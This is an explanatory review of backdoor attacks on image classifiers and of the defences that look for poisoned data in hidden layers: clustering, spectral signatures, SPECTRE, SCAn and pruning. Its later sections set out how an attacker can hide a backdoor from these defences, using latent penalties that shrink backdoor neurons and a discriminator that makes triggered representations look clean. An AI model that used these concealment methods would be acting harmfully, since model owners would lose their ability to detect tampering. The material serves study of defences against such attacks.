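# Backdoor attacks that hide in a network's internal representations: latent penalties, trained trigger generators and their effect on defences

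## What is a backdoor attack, and what does each kind of attacker control?

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine learning model so that it behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output the attacker chose whenever an input carries a secret signal. The hidden rule in the trained model is the backdoor, and the signal that activates it is the trigger. In an image, the trigger can be a small patch, a second picture blended in at low strength, a slight warp of the whole frame, or noise too faint for a person to notice. Nearly all the evidence on hiding a backdoor inside a network's internal layers comes from academic experiments on image classifiers, so the findings may not apply to other systems.

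Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that an honestly trained model misclassifies them. An adversarial example works on an unmodified model, and the alteration usually works on only one image. A backdoor attacker has to change the model first, but can then activate the same hidden rule with many images.

### A white square on a traffic sign

In a simple example from *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues planted a backdoor in a traffic sign classifier to test a defence. The classifier sorts photographs of German traffic signs, scaled to 32 by 32 pixels, into 43 classes. They picked one class at random as the target class, the label that the network should give to any image containing the trigger. The trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels. They stamped it on the bottom right corner of some training images, changed the labels of those images to the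 target class, and trained the network on the mixture of altered and unaltered images.

Suppose the target class is "speed limit". Images of stop signs and warning signs stamped with the white square then enter the training set with the label "speed limit". The square is the only thing these images reliably share, so the network can fit their labels by associating the square with the speed limit class. The altered training images are called poisoned samples, and the unaltered ones are called clean samples. "Triggered input" is a broader term that also includes stamped signs the classifier sees when it is in use.

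Wang and colleagues write the stamping as a formula that covers many triggers besides squares:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Here x is the original image, Δ is the trigger pattern, and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. For the white square, m equals 1 on sixteen pixels and 0 everywhere else. Setting m to 0.1 everywhere and using a second photograph as Δ blends that photograph faintly into x. A warp does not fit this form because it moves pixels instead of overlaying a pattern on them.

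Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model classifies as the attacker intends. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. With about one in ten training images poisoned, the traffic-sign classifier reached an ASR of 97.40% and a clean accuracy of 96.51%. A model that the same team trained on clean data reached 96.83%, which is about 40 fewer mistakes on the 12,630 test images. An owner who measures only accuracy has no reason to suspect an attack, and cannot measure the ASR without knowing the trigger or reconstructing one.

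### BadNets, the plain baseline

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the recipe of stamping, relabelling and training. Later work uses it as the baseline for a backdoor that is not concealed inside the network. The first experiments used handwritten digits, and one of the triggers was a single bright pixel in the corner. They covered all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on triggered images was at most 0.09%, and the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained on clean data.

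They then used American traffic signs, grouped into three broad classes. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. With each trigger, the network labelled more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean images stayed between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. The team also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

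Gu and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why one network can hold both rules. An attacker free to change the architecture could add a second network that detects the trigger, plus a final layer that overrides the normal answer whenever the detector fires. A customer who has specified the architecture would notice the extra parts. The attacker therefore has to produce the same behaviour within the original design, and can find weights that do so by training on poisoned data. In the traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present, which is quite close to the imagined detector.

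Attackers can also choose which label each triggered image gets. In an all-to-one attack, as *A4O* (2025) uses the term, the target label is the same for every image. In an all-to-all attack, each class is relabelled as the next one. Gu and colleagues mapped digit i to digit i + 1, and *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) maps class y to class y + 1. The network can ignore the rest of the image in an all-to-one attack, because the trigger alone determines the output, but in an all-to-all attack it must still recognise a triggered 3 as a 3 in order to output 4. The plain BadNets recipe achieved this on digits, with an average error of 0.56% on triggered images.

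### From pixels to a latent representation

A classifier of this type has two parts. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, write it as F = l ∘ f, where f is a feature extractor and l is the last linear layer. The feature extractor turns an image x into a vector of activations h = f(x), which is the latent representation of that image. The linear layer then computes one score per class,

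s_c = w_c · h + b_c,

and the class with the highest score becomes the prediction. In the German traffic-sign network, h is a list of 512 numbers and the last layer turns it into 43 scores. Researchers can take latent representations from any hidden layer. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, explain that defences usually work on the penultimate layer, the last one before the output, since it holds the highest-level features that the network extracts.

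The last layer receives only h, so the backdoor works on a stamped stop sign exactly when the feature extractor produces an h for which the target class outscores the other 42 classes. This condition is fairly loose, because the region of the 512-dimensional space that satisfies it includes points that are far apart. A clean speed-limit sign and a stamped stop sign can therefore have very different values of h and still get the same label.

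With a plain backdoor, the representations of clean and triggered images tend to lie apart. Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons of the penultimate layer by how differently they responded to the two kinds of image. The top 1% of neurons, about five out of 512 in the traffic-sign network, were enough to keep the attack working with all the others set to zero. The average activation of those neurons was about 43 on clean images and 304 on triggered ones. Separability-based defences are designed to detect gaps of this sort. But the arithmetic of the last layer doesn't require a gap, so an attacker who can shape the representation h can try to remove it.

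### Who holds the model and who holds the data

How much an attacker can shape h depends on what the attacker controls. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the American standards institute, distinguishes several attacker capabilities, including control of the training data, the model's parameters and the source code. It also notes that a backdoor attacker needs some access both to plant the rule and, later, to present the trigger. For backdoors that hide in latent representations, two kinds of attacker matter most.

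| | Training-control attacker | Poison-only attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Data, labels, loss function, training settings and final weights | Some training images and, often, their labels |
| Typical route | A dishonest training service, or a model posted online | A dataset posted online, or one contributor among many |
| Share of training data altered | Any share, up to all of it | Small, commonly 5% or less |
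| Defender holds | The finished model and usually a few clean samples | The full training set, the training process and the resulting model |
| Defender can inspect | Weights, plus activations and outputs on the defender's own inputs | All of that, plus the latent representation of every training sample |

BadNets describes an attacker who controls training. A customer sends an architecture and a training set to a training service and gets back a set of weights. The customer tests the model on validation images that the service has never seen and accepts it if the accuracy reaches an agreed threshold. As long as the model passes this test, the service can do whatever it likes, including adding poisoned samples, changing the learning rate or setting weights by hand. In some of the digit attacks, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the step size or the batch size before the training error converged.

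The same attacker can also upload a backdoored model to a public repository and wait for someone to download it. The backdoor can survive retraining. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their backdoored American traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs, it classified 74.9% of clean images correctly and 61.6% of triggered ones. A network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, got 72.7% and 70.2%.

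Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) observe in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* that a customer who supplies a training set cannot trust that the provider trained on it. The attacker keeps the poisoned samples, so the customer cannot use any defence that works by searching the training data. The customer can still use defences that examine the model itself with the help of some correctly labelled images, and Wang and colleagues assume a defender in this position. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) assumes a defender with no samples at all, who can only feed vectors into the last part of the network and record the scores. Jia and colleagues instead propose that the customer have several providers repeat stretches of the training, then compare the resulting models. This depends on some of the providers being honest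 and on the dishonest ones not colluding.

The poison-only attacker controls far less, only p of the n training images in the notation of Qi and colleagues. The attacker may replace each of those images x with a triggered version T(x) and change its label y. The victim chooses everything else and trains from scratch. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a typical route, in which the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, and a victim downloads it and trains on it.

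Such an attacker has to stay inconspicuous. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of text models, notes that most work in the wider literature on this setting keeps the poisoned share at 5% or lower to avoid alerting whoever builds the model. A malicious model builder has no such limit and could poison the entire training set. The one-in-ten share in the white-square example is therefore somewhat high for an attacker who only contributes data.

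The defender is also much better off here. *SCR* (2026) describes a defender who has full access to the training data and can choose any architecture and training method, but does not know whether the data is poisoned, how much of it is poisoned, or which class the attack targets. This defender can train a trial model, run every training image through it, and compare the latent representations class by class. Papers differ on whether the defender also has trusted clean images. *SCR* allows a small set, while *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) allows none. *SoK* (2025), which examines how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, assumes a clean holdout set under every threat model it lists.

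BadNets falls on both sides of this division. It was presented as an attack by a dishonest trainer, but its core method is only data poisoning, and Qi and colleagues class it as a poison-only attack. The overlap matters little when BadNets is used as a plain baseline. The distinction is important for attacks that alter the loss function, because someone who only contributes images could not carry them out, and an evaluation that mixes the two settings can mislead.

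### Attacks that anticipate the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it will face, whereas a static attack, such as BadNets, takes no account of any defence. This distinction concerns what the attacker knows, regardless of what the attacker controls. NIST places adaptive attacks among those in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its protections. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* tests a weaker adaptive attacker, who knows that the defence exists but can only edit the dataset.

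Tan and Shokri argued in 2019 that the backdoor defences of the time all assumed, without saying so, that the attacker was unaware of them. Attackers who know about the defences have two main strategies for hiding a backdoor in the hidden layers. One is to add a latent penalty to the training objective. This term grows with the difference between the latent representations of triggered and clean inputs, so training pushes the two together. The other is to train a second neural network, a trigger generator, jointly with the classifier. The generator gives each image its own trigger, and the classifier's weights adjust to those triggers as they develop. In their original form, both strategies require control of the training process.

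## How do defences find poisoned data in a network's hidden layers?

Searching a trial network's latent representations for poisoned samples works only if those samples and the clean ones end up in different places. Qi and colleagues call this the latent separability assumption and state it class by class. For each label c, let

H_c = { f(x_i) : y_i = c }

be the set of latent representations of all training samples with that label, including samples that got the label from an attacker. If c is the target class, the assumption is that H_c splits into two separate clusters, one clean and one poisoned. If c is any other class, H_c should form a single homogeneous cluster.

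A separability-based defence needs a test for whether a class contains one cluster or two, and a rule for dividing the class when it contains two. The defender deletes the suspect cluster and trains a new network on the rest. Natural variety within a class makes the test harder. A class of warning signs, for example, has many subgroups, and a defender who mistakes one of them for poison will delete clean data.

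### Why poisoned samples tend to stand apart

Qi and colleagues give two explanations that they regard as complementary. One is that the trigger has to outweigh the image's own features. A stop sign stamped with a white square still has its usual shape, colour and lettering, which raise the score for "stop". To give "speed limit" the highest score, the network tends to learn a very strong internal response to the square. Only poisoned samples produce that response, and it moves their internal representations away from those of clean speed-limit signs.

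The other explanation is that the network learns a shortcut, associating the square with the target label without using anything it has learned about signs. In effect it learns two nearly unrelated tasks, and nothing in ordinary training pushes the samples from those tasks toward similar representations.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, report an experiment that fits both accounts. They stamped a trigger on 200 German traffic signs from a single class, 0.5% of the training set, and labelled them as the target class. The trained network assigned 54.6% of stamped images from all classes to the target class. When they stamped the trigger on random images that belonged to no class, the network assigned 98.7% of them to the target class, so the trigger largely determined the output regardless of the rest of the image.

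### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) applies the assumption directly. The defender records the last hidden layer's activations for every training sample and groups them by class. Distances become less informative in high dimensions, so the defender first reduces each vector to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, which re-expresses data as a few statistically independent signals. The k-means algorithm then divides each class into two clusters. It assigns every point to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats.

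This procedure returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether either of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tested several ways to decide:

- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify that cluster. Let l be the number of samples that get their training label, and p the number that go to the most common other class. If l/p is below 1, the cluster counts as poisoned, and the other class is probably where the images came from.
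- **Relative size.** With 15% of a class poisoned, the clusters usually split 85 to 15. Clean classes split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30.
- **Silhouette score.** For each sample, a is the mean distance to the other members of its own cluster and b is the mean distance to the members of the other cluster. The sample's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the defender averages this over the class.

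A sample whose average distance is 2 to the other points in its cluster and 8 to those in the nearest other cluster has a silhouette score of 0.75, which indicates compact clusters far apart. With distances of 5 and 5.5, the score is 0.09, and the clusters largely overlap. In tests by Chen and colleagues, clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11 and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33. Because these ranges overlap, no threshold is fully reliable, and the team preferred reclassification even though it requires training another network.

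On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the clustering sorted 99.97% of samples correctly, compared with 58.6% for the same procedure on raw pixels. The separation therefore arises in the network and is not simply a property of the images. The method also sorted every sample correctly on American traffic signs and on film reviews, where the trigger was a signature at the end of the text. It still worked when the target class was the varied group of warning signs. Chen and colleagues suggest that a poisoned image keeps much of the representation of its original class, which the network must distinguish from the target class anyway.

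Tan and Shokri measured the quality of such clusters with the adjusted Rand index. The ordinary Rand index takes every pair of samples and checks whether two groupings agree on putting the pair together or apart. Here one grouping is the k-means result and the other is the true division into clean and poisoned. If R is the share of pairs on which they agree and E is the share expected by chance, the adjusted index is

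(R − E) / (1 − E),

so perfect agreement gives 1 and random grouping gives about 0. Only an evaluator who knows which samples are poisoned can compute it. A defender can compute the silhouette score from the k-means clusters alone.

Tan and Shokri obtained indices between 0.979 and 0.998 against a plain white-square backdoor on four combinations of network and dataset. After they removed the more heavily poisoned cluster and retrained, the ASR was at most 1.9%. However, k-means finds large groups easily, and poisoned samples made up 31% of the target class on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 46% on the German traffic signs.

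### Spectral signatures

Two-means clustering has to find a good split of the whole class. Spectral signatures, a defence that Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed, instead looks for one direction in which a minority of samples has moved. For each class, the defender:

1. computes the mean representation h̄ and subtracts it from every h_i;
2. finds the direction v in which the centred representations vary most, using singular value decomposition;
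3. gives each sample the score ((h_i − h̄) · v)²;
4. removes the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned samples expected;
5. retrains from scratch on what remains.

This works if the poisoned group makes v point towards itself. Suppose a share ε of the class is poisoned and the mean of the poisoned samples differs from the clean mean by a vector δ. The covariance of the whole class is then

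Σ = (1 − ε) Σ_clean + ε Σ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε) δδᵀ.

The last term adds variance only along the shift, in an amount that depends on the shift's size and the share of poisoned samples.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of a class is poisoned, the shift has length d, and the poisoned and clean images each have variance 1 along it. The total variance in that direction is then 1 + 0.0475 d². If the clean images also vary naturally in another direction, perhaps with lighting, and the variance there is 2, the shift becomes the main direction only when 0.0475 d² exceeds 1, which requires d to be greater than about 4.6.

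With d = 6, the variance along the shift is 2.71, so v points in that direction. The class mean lies 0.3 from the clean centre and 5.7 from the poisoned centre. Scores average about 1.1 for clean samples and 33.5 for poisoned ones. In a class of 5,000 with 250 poisoned samples, the defence removes 375 samples. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, these include nearly all the poisoned samples and about 125 clean ones.

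With d = 1, the variance along the shift is only 1.05, and v points in the lighting direction, where poisoned and clean samples look alike. The 375 removed samples then include about 19 poisoned ones, no more than random removal would be expected to catch.

The threshold also depends on the poisoned share. With the other numbers unchanged, it is about 2.2 when 31% of the class is poisoned and about 5.9 when 3% is. A defence that succeeds in a heavily poisoned test may therefore miss the same shift in a lightly poisoned dataset. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups when the squared length of the shift is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. In the 5% example, d must be at least about 15.5 to meet this condition, but the method can succeed with much smaller shifts.

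As expected, when the team added poisoned aeroplanes to CIFAR-10's bird class, the largest singular value, which reflects the spread along v, rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. When they added 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, at most seven survived the removal step on their main network. With 250, up to 57 survived. Retraining still brought the ASR close to the error rate of a network trained on clean data, measured on the same triggered images. The defence still worked when the team merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class, which increases the natural variance.

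Other attacks leave less of a shift to find. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack whose poisoned images do not visibly carry the trigger. In a test with 100 poisoned images among 800, spectral signatures removed 135 images. The defender knew which class to examine, but for most pairs of classes none of the removed images were poisoned, and in the best case they included almost half of the poisoned images.

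### Whitening the data first: SPECTRE

In the illustration, the natural variance of 2 hides any shift shorter than 4.6. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) removes this obstacle by rescaling the representations before searching for poisoned data. It estimates the mean and covariance of the clean samples with robust statistics, which limit how much a corrupted minority can change an estimate. It then whitens the data with a linear transformation that gives the clean samples variance 1 in every direction.

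With d = 3, the variance along the shift is 1.43, so spectral signatures would pick out the lighting direction, where the variance is 2. Whitening reduces the variance along the lighting direction to 1, which leaves the shift with the larger variance. With d = 1, whitening cannot help much because the clean and poisoned groups overlap heavily even if the defender knows the exact direction of the shift.

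The defender needs a robust estimate of the covariance, because whitening with a covariance computed from all the samples also flattens the variance that the poisoned samples added. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) describes an idealised case in which all directions then become equivalent, so the direction of greatest variance points towards the poisoned samples only by chance.

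SPECTRE then gives each whitened sample a quantum entropy (QUE) score, which is usually higher for poisoned samples. In the version that Qi and colleagues tested, the defence picks the class with the highest QUE score and removes 1.5 times as many samples as were poisoned, all from that class. With 150 poisoned samples, SPECTRE would remove 225 samples, while spectral signatures would remove 225 from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 2,250 in total. SPECTRE therefore discards much less clean data, but it finds no poisoned samples if the highest score falls on the wrong class.

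### SCAn and attacks limited to one source class

Tang and colleagues developed their defence, SCAn (statistical contamination analyser), after finding that a small change to the poisoned data made clustering much harder. In their targeted contamination attack, TaCT, the trigger is meant to work only on images from a chosen source class. The attacker adds cover images, which come from other classes and carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the network has to use both the trigger and the image's content.

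On German traffic signs, with 2% of the training data poisoned and another 0.1% used as cover images, the network classified 97.0% of triggered source-class images as the target class, but only 12.1% of triggered images from other classes. Poisoned and clean representations were mixed together in a two-dimensional plot, and the silhouette scores from activation clustering no longer distinguished the target class from the others.

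SCAn compares each class with the rest of the dataset. It treats a representation as a sum,

h = μ_c + e,

where μ_c is an identity shared by every image in class c, and e is variation such as lighting or pose. The key assumption is that e follows the same distribution in every class. The defender can then learn what normal variation looks like from a small set of trusted images; Tang and colleagues tried sets between 1% and 10% of the size of the training set.

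For each class, SCAn fits one model with a single identity and another with two, μ₁ and μ₂. To fit the second model, it splits the samples randomly, estimates both identities, and computes the direction that best separates them, S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), where S is the covariance of the variation. It uses this direction to reassign each sample to one of the two identities, and repeats the process until the split is stable. SCAn then uses a likelihood-ratio test to check whether two identities fit the class better than one. If they do, it reports the class as contaminated, and the defender can remove the samples assigned to the second identity.

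A defence can therefore tell the groups apart even when the gap between them is small, provided the gap is large compared with normal variation in the same direction. Tang and colleagues argue that the assumption that classes vary in the same ways is realistic for faces and traffic signs. It is a stronger assumption for a dataset such as CIFAR-10, since frogs and lorries vary in different ways.

### Pruning by activation difference

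The four methods so far need the poisoned training set. A customer who has received only a finished model can use pruning by activation difference, the method from *Neural Cleanse*, which removes neurons instead of samples. The defender first reconstructs a likely trigger by searching, for each class, for the smallest change that sends all inputs to that class. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor. The defender then ranks the neurons as in the white-square example, by the gap in average activation,

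| z̄_clean,n − z̄_triggered,n |,

and switches them off, largest gap first, until the trigger stops working.

Pruning requires the backdoor to be concentrated in a few neurons that normal classification doesn't need. If a shift of length 6 is spread evenly over 512 neurons, each neuron's average activation changes by only about 0.27, and none may stand out. Spectral signatures could still detect the combined shift.

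Tan and Shokri found that these conditions often fail even for an ordinary white-square backdoor. They gave the defence the true trigger, so reconstruction errors could not have affected the results. On one network trained on German traffic signs, pruning eliminated the backdoor but lowered accuracy by about 8%. On two of their four combinations of network and dataset, accuracy fell below 40% before the backdoor was gone. Reconstruction can also fail. Tang and colleagues tested *Neural Cleanse* against TaCT, an attack whose trigger does not work on every image, and found that it flagged the target class in only 89 of 1,376 backdoored models.

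### Results against ordinary attacks

Qi and colleagues compared the four data-filtering defences under the same conditions. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned samples, about 0.3% of the training set and 3% of the target class. The six attacks were BadNets, which uses a patch; Blend, which uses a faintly blended picture; TaCT; Dynamic and ISSBA, which give each image its own trigger; and CL, a clean-label attack, which leaves the labels of its poisoned samples correct. None includes a step to counter all four defences. The table gives the percentage of poisoned samples that each defence removed.

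| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 0.47 |
| Dynamic | 87.8 | 30.6 | 62.9 | 99.8 | 0.44 |
| CL | 94.4 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 0.40 |
| ISSBA | 63.5 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 100.0 | 0.39 |
| TaCT | 62.9 | 33.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.29 |
| Blend | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 0.26 |

The silhouette scores here are calculated from the true clean and poisoned groups, whereas Chen and colleagues used k-means clusters, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

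SPECTRE removed between 96.4% and 100% of the poisoned samples but only 0.2% of the clean ones, and the attack success rate after retraining was at most 7.7%. These results agree with Hayase and colleagues' claim that their defence completely or almost completely removes successful benchmark backdoors. They are also good evidence that all six attacks leave some separation between poisoned and clean samples in this network, including TaCT, which Tang and colleagues designed to reduce it.

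The other defences were much less dependable. Activation clustering missed Blend and ISSBA completely. Each figure is an average of three runs, so its intermediate results probably combine successful and failed runs. Against CL, it removed 33.3% of the poisoned samples and left an ASR of 62.2%, about two-thirds of the original 93.6%. One successful run and two complete failures would give almost exactly these numbers.

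A backdoor can also survive the removal of most of its poisoned samples. Spectral signatures removed 62.9% of TaCT's poisoned samples, but after retraining, the remaining 56 or so still produced an attack success rate of 96.4%. Removing a similar share of ISSBA's samples reduced its success rate to 1.1%. The percentage removed therefore doesn't reliably show whether a defence worked, so the network needs to be retrained and tested with the trigger.

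Defences generally worked better when there were more poisoned samples. When Qi and colleagues raised the number from 150 to 300, activation clustering's removal rate rose from 0% to 85.3% for Blend and from 30.6% to 95.7% for Dynamic, though the method still found none of the ISSBA samples.

These comparisons favour the defences in two ways. Qi and colleagues used the true amount of poison, which a real defender would have to guess, to set how many samples spectral signatures and SPECTRE removed. They also trained each backdoored model with and without data augmentation (randomly flipping or cropping the training images) and reported whichever result was better for the defence.

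SPECTRE's lead did not carry over to every dataset. On German traffic signs it removed none of the poisoned samples from Dynamic, TaCT or Blend, possibly because its highest score fell on the wrong class. Spectral signatures removed 96.2%, 97.5% and 70.9% of them, but also discarded 17.8% of the clean data. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which studies attacks on methods that compress a large training set into a small synthetic one, found that SPECTRE could not separate poisoned from clean samples on CIFAR-10. SPECTRE also removed almost nothing against two attacks outside the table, which Qi and colleagues designed to suppress this separation.

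## How does an added loss term pull triggered and clean representations together?

An attacker who controls training can penalise the gap between triggered and clean representations directly. In the simplest case the trigger stays fixed, for example as a white square, and only the classifier's weights change. The training objective becomes

L_total = L_task + λ · L_latent.

L_task is the ordinary classification loss, which trains the network to label clean images correctly and stamped images as the target class. L_latent is the latent penalty, weighted by λ. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary backdoor training. If λ is too large, the network can lower the total loss by giving every image nearly the same representation, which ruins its accuracy.

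Training can reduce both loss terms at once because many different representations of a stamped stop sign lead to the label "speed limit". The penalty can therefore move the stamped sign's representation towards those of clean speed-limit signs without changing the label. Attacks of this kind differ mainly in what the penalty matches.

### Shrinking the neurons that pruning would remove

Tan and Shokri built one penalty against a single defence, pruning by activation difference. If an attacker multiplies a neuron's average activations on clean and triggered inputs by a small number k, the gap between them also shrinks by a factor of k, and the neuron drops down the defence's ranking. The attack has three steps:

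1. Train an ordinary backdoored network and prune it until its accuracy has fallen by 8%. Treat the neurons removed so far as the backdoor neurons.
2. Record the latent representation of each input in the original backdoored network. Multiply the activations of the backdoor neurons by k and leave the others unchanged.
3. Train the network again with a penalty equal to the mean squared difference between its representations and these altered ones.

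They set k to 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶. With k = 10⁻⁵, the gap of about 261 that Wang and colleagues measured in their most affected traffic-sign neurons would become about 0.003. Making the next layer's weights on those neurons 100,000 times larger would then keep the class scores unchanged.

Tan and Shokri tested this on a 100-layer DenseNet image classifier trained on German traffic signs. Pruning now first removed the neurons needed for ordinary classification. Accuracy fell sharply, while the attack success rate rose because the backdoor signal became stronger relative to what was left.

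However, this trick doesn't mix the clean and triggered groups, because it shrinks both the gap between them at each neuron and that neuron's normal variation by the same factor. A defender who divided each gap by that variation would recover the original ranking. The whitening step in SPECTRE should undo the change for the same reason.

### Training a discriminator to find any difference

Their other penalty, which they call adversarial embedding, is not tied to one defence. It uses a second network, the discriminator D, which receives a latent representation f(x) and estimates whether it came from a triggered or a clean input. Let B(x) be 1 for a triggered input and 0 for a clean one, and let L_D be the discriminator's cross-entropy loss, which is low when its estimates are accurate. The two networks then have opposing objectives:

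- the discriminator minimises L_D(D(f(x)), B(x));
- the classifier minimises L_task − λ · L_D(D(f(x)), B(x)).

The minus sign means that the classifier's loss falls when the discriminator makes mistakes. Suppose stamped signs produce an unusually high value in one neuron. The discriminator learns to use that neuron, and the classifier's next updates reduce the difference. The discriminator then learns to use another difference, such as an unusual combination of values across several neurons. Training can therefore remove differences without the attacker having to identify them.

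The discriminator was small, with layers of 256, 128 and 1 units, and λ was between 10 and 50. Tan and Shokri added random noise to the discriminator's inputs, with a standard deviation that started at 0.1 and was divided by ten after each epoch (one pass through the training data). They report that both losses settled at constant values, which shows only that the two networks had stopped improving against each other. A more capable discriminator, or one trained on a different layer, might still have distinguished triggered from clean representations.

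### Results against filtering, clustering and pruning

Tan and Shokri trained DenseNet and a 19-layer VGG network on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs. They stamped a white square on 5% of the training images and gave those images the target label. They trained each network normally for 100 epochs to get a baseline, then continued training with the discriminator, in most cases for 30 epochs. They ran each filter on the latent representations from the attacker's network, then trained a new network on the data that the filter kept.

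Each cell in the table gives the baseline first and the result with the discriminator second. An adjusted Rand index near 0 means a random split, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Network and dataset | Poisoned samples left by spectral signatures | ASR after that filter | Adjusted Rand index | ASR after removing a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.7% → 63.0% | 1.1% → 97.3% | 0.979 → 0.182 | 1.7% → 76.4% |
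| DenseNet, traffic signs | 1.5% → 68.5% | 0.0% → 89.9% | 0.997 → 0.271 | 0.0% → 91.4% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2.4% → 46.9% | 1.5% → 97.3% | 0.998 → 0.0006 | 1.9% → 96.2% |
| VGG, traffic signs | 0.6% → 54.4% | 0.3% → 90.3% | 0.997 → 0.642 | 1.1% → 74.3% |

Both filters went from nearly eliminating the backdoor to leaving it largely intact. But this does not mean that the two groups always overlapped.

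Spectral signatures removed 1.5 times as many samples as were poisoned, or 46.5% of the target class on CIFAR-10 and 69% on the traffic signs. Removing the same number at random would leave 53.5% of the poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 and 31% on the traffic signs. The two CIFAR-10 results were 63.0% and 46.9% left, so the filter did little worse or better than chance.

On the traffic signs, about twice as many poisoned samples survived as random removal would leave. With DenseNet, the filter should have left about 1,240 of roughly 4,000 images in the target class, and 1,263 poisoned images remained. Rounding explains the small excess, so nearly every image left in the class must have been poisoned. The filter still separated the two groups, but it scored the clean images higher and discarded them. Poisoned images made up 46% of this class, so the class mean lay almost midway between the groups.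 A modest change in their spread or position could therefore reverse which group scored higher.

The clustering results also vary. For VGG, the index of 0.0006 on CIFAR-10 means the clusters were no better than random, while 0.642 on the traffic signs still indicates considerable separation. With two groups of nearly equal size and similar error rates in each, a score of 0.642 corresponds to sorting about 90% of samples correctly. That would leave roughly 180 of the 1,844 poisoned images in the data, and the retrained network still had an ASR of 74.3%. A high ASR after filtering can therefore reflect how few poisoned samples a backdoor needs, as well as how well the attack hid them.

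The discriminator did less well against pruning. Tan and Shokri excluded two of the four combinations because pruning had already failed on the ordinary backdoor. On VGG with CIFAR-10, where they had to train for 1,000 epochs, pruning still eliminated the backdoor, but only after accuracy had dropped to 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Pruning had barely reduced the accuracy of the ordinary backdoored network. The discriminator therefore made pruning impractical, but the penalty designed specifically against pruning resisted it better.

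*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tests a separate implementation of the discriminator attack on ten BadNets models. The MMBD detector, which checks whole models for backdoors, flagged none of them, and an improved version flagged four. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the attack can evade a detector it was not trained against.

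These filtering tests differ from a normal data-poisoning case because the defender searched the poisoned data using a network that the attacker had trained. A defender with the data could instead train a network without the penalty, which might remove the concealment. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* offers some evidence for this. It tested an attack whose loss makes poisoned features resemble clean ones, and which reached an ASR of 80.84% with a clean accuracy of 75.58%. When the defender trained with the paper's own method, the ASR was 1.90% and the clean accuracy was 90.03%. The paper attributes the defence's success to the fact that this concealment is hard to transfer to a model trained without the attacker's loss.

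### Why the match can hold only within the target class

Tan and Shokri say they aim to make the distribution of triggered representations approximately equal to that of clean ones. An all-to-one attack that works cannot achieve this if the clean distribution includes inputs of every class.

Let A be the set of representations that the rest of the network assigns to the target class. The share of triggered inputs in A is the ASR. Let q be the share of clean inputs in A. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set, so it must be at least as large as the difference for A:

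TV(triggered, clean) ≥ ASR − q.

If a classifier is accurate and its ten classes are equally common, q is about 0.1. With an ASR of 99%, the distance is then at least 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. A discriminator that labels an input "triggered" whenever the input's representation lies in A would be right on 99% of triggered inputs and 90% of clean ones, without having learned anything about the trigger.

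No choice of λ can avoid this limit while keeping the ASR high. At a distance of 0.5, the attacker can reach an ASR of at most about 60%. The limit is stricter with more classes, and with 43 equally common classes the minimum distance would be about 0.97. The limit applies at any hidden layer whose activations fully determine the prediction. It does not apply in the same way to an all-to-all attack, where triggered inputs can be spread across the classes as clean ones are.

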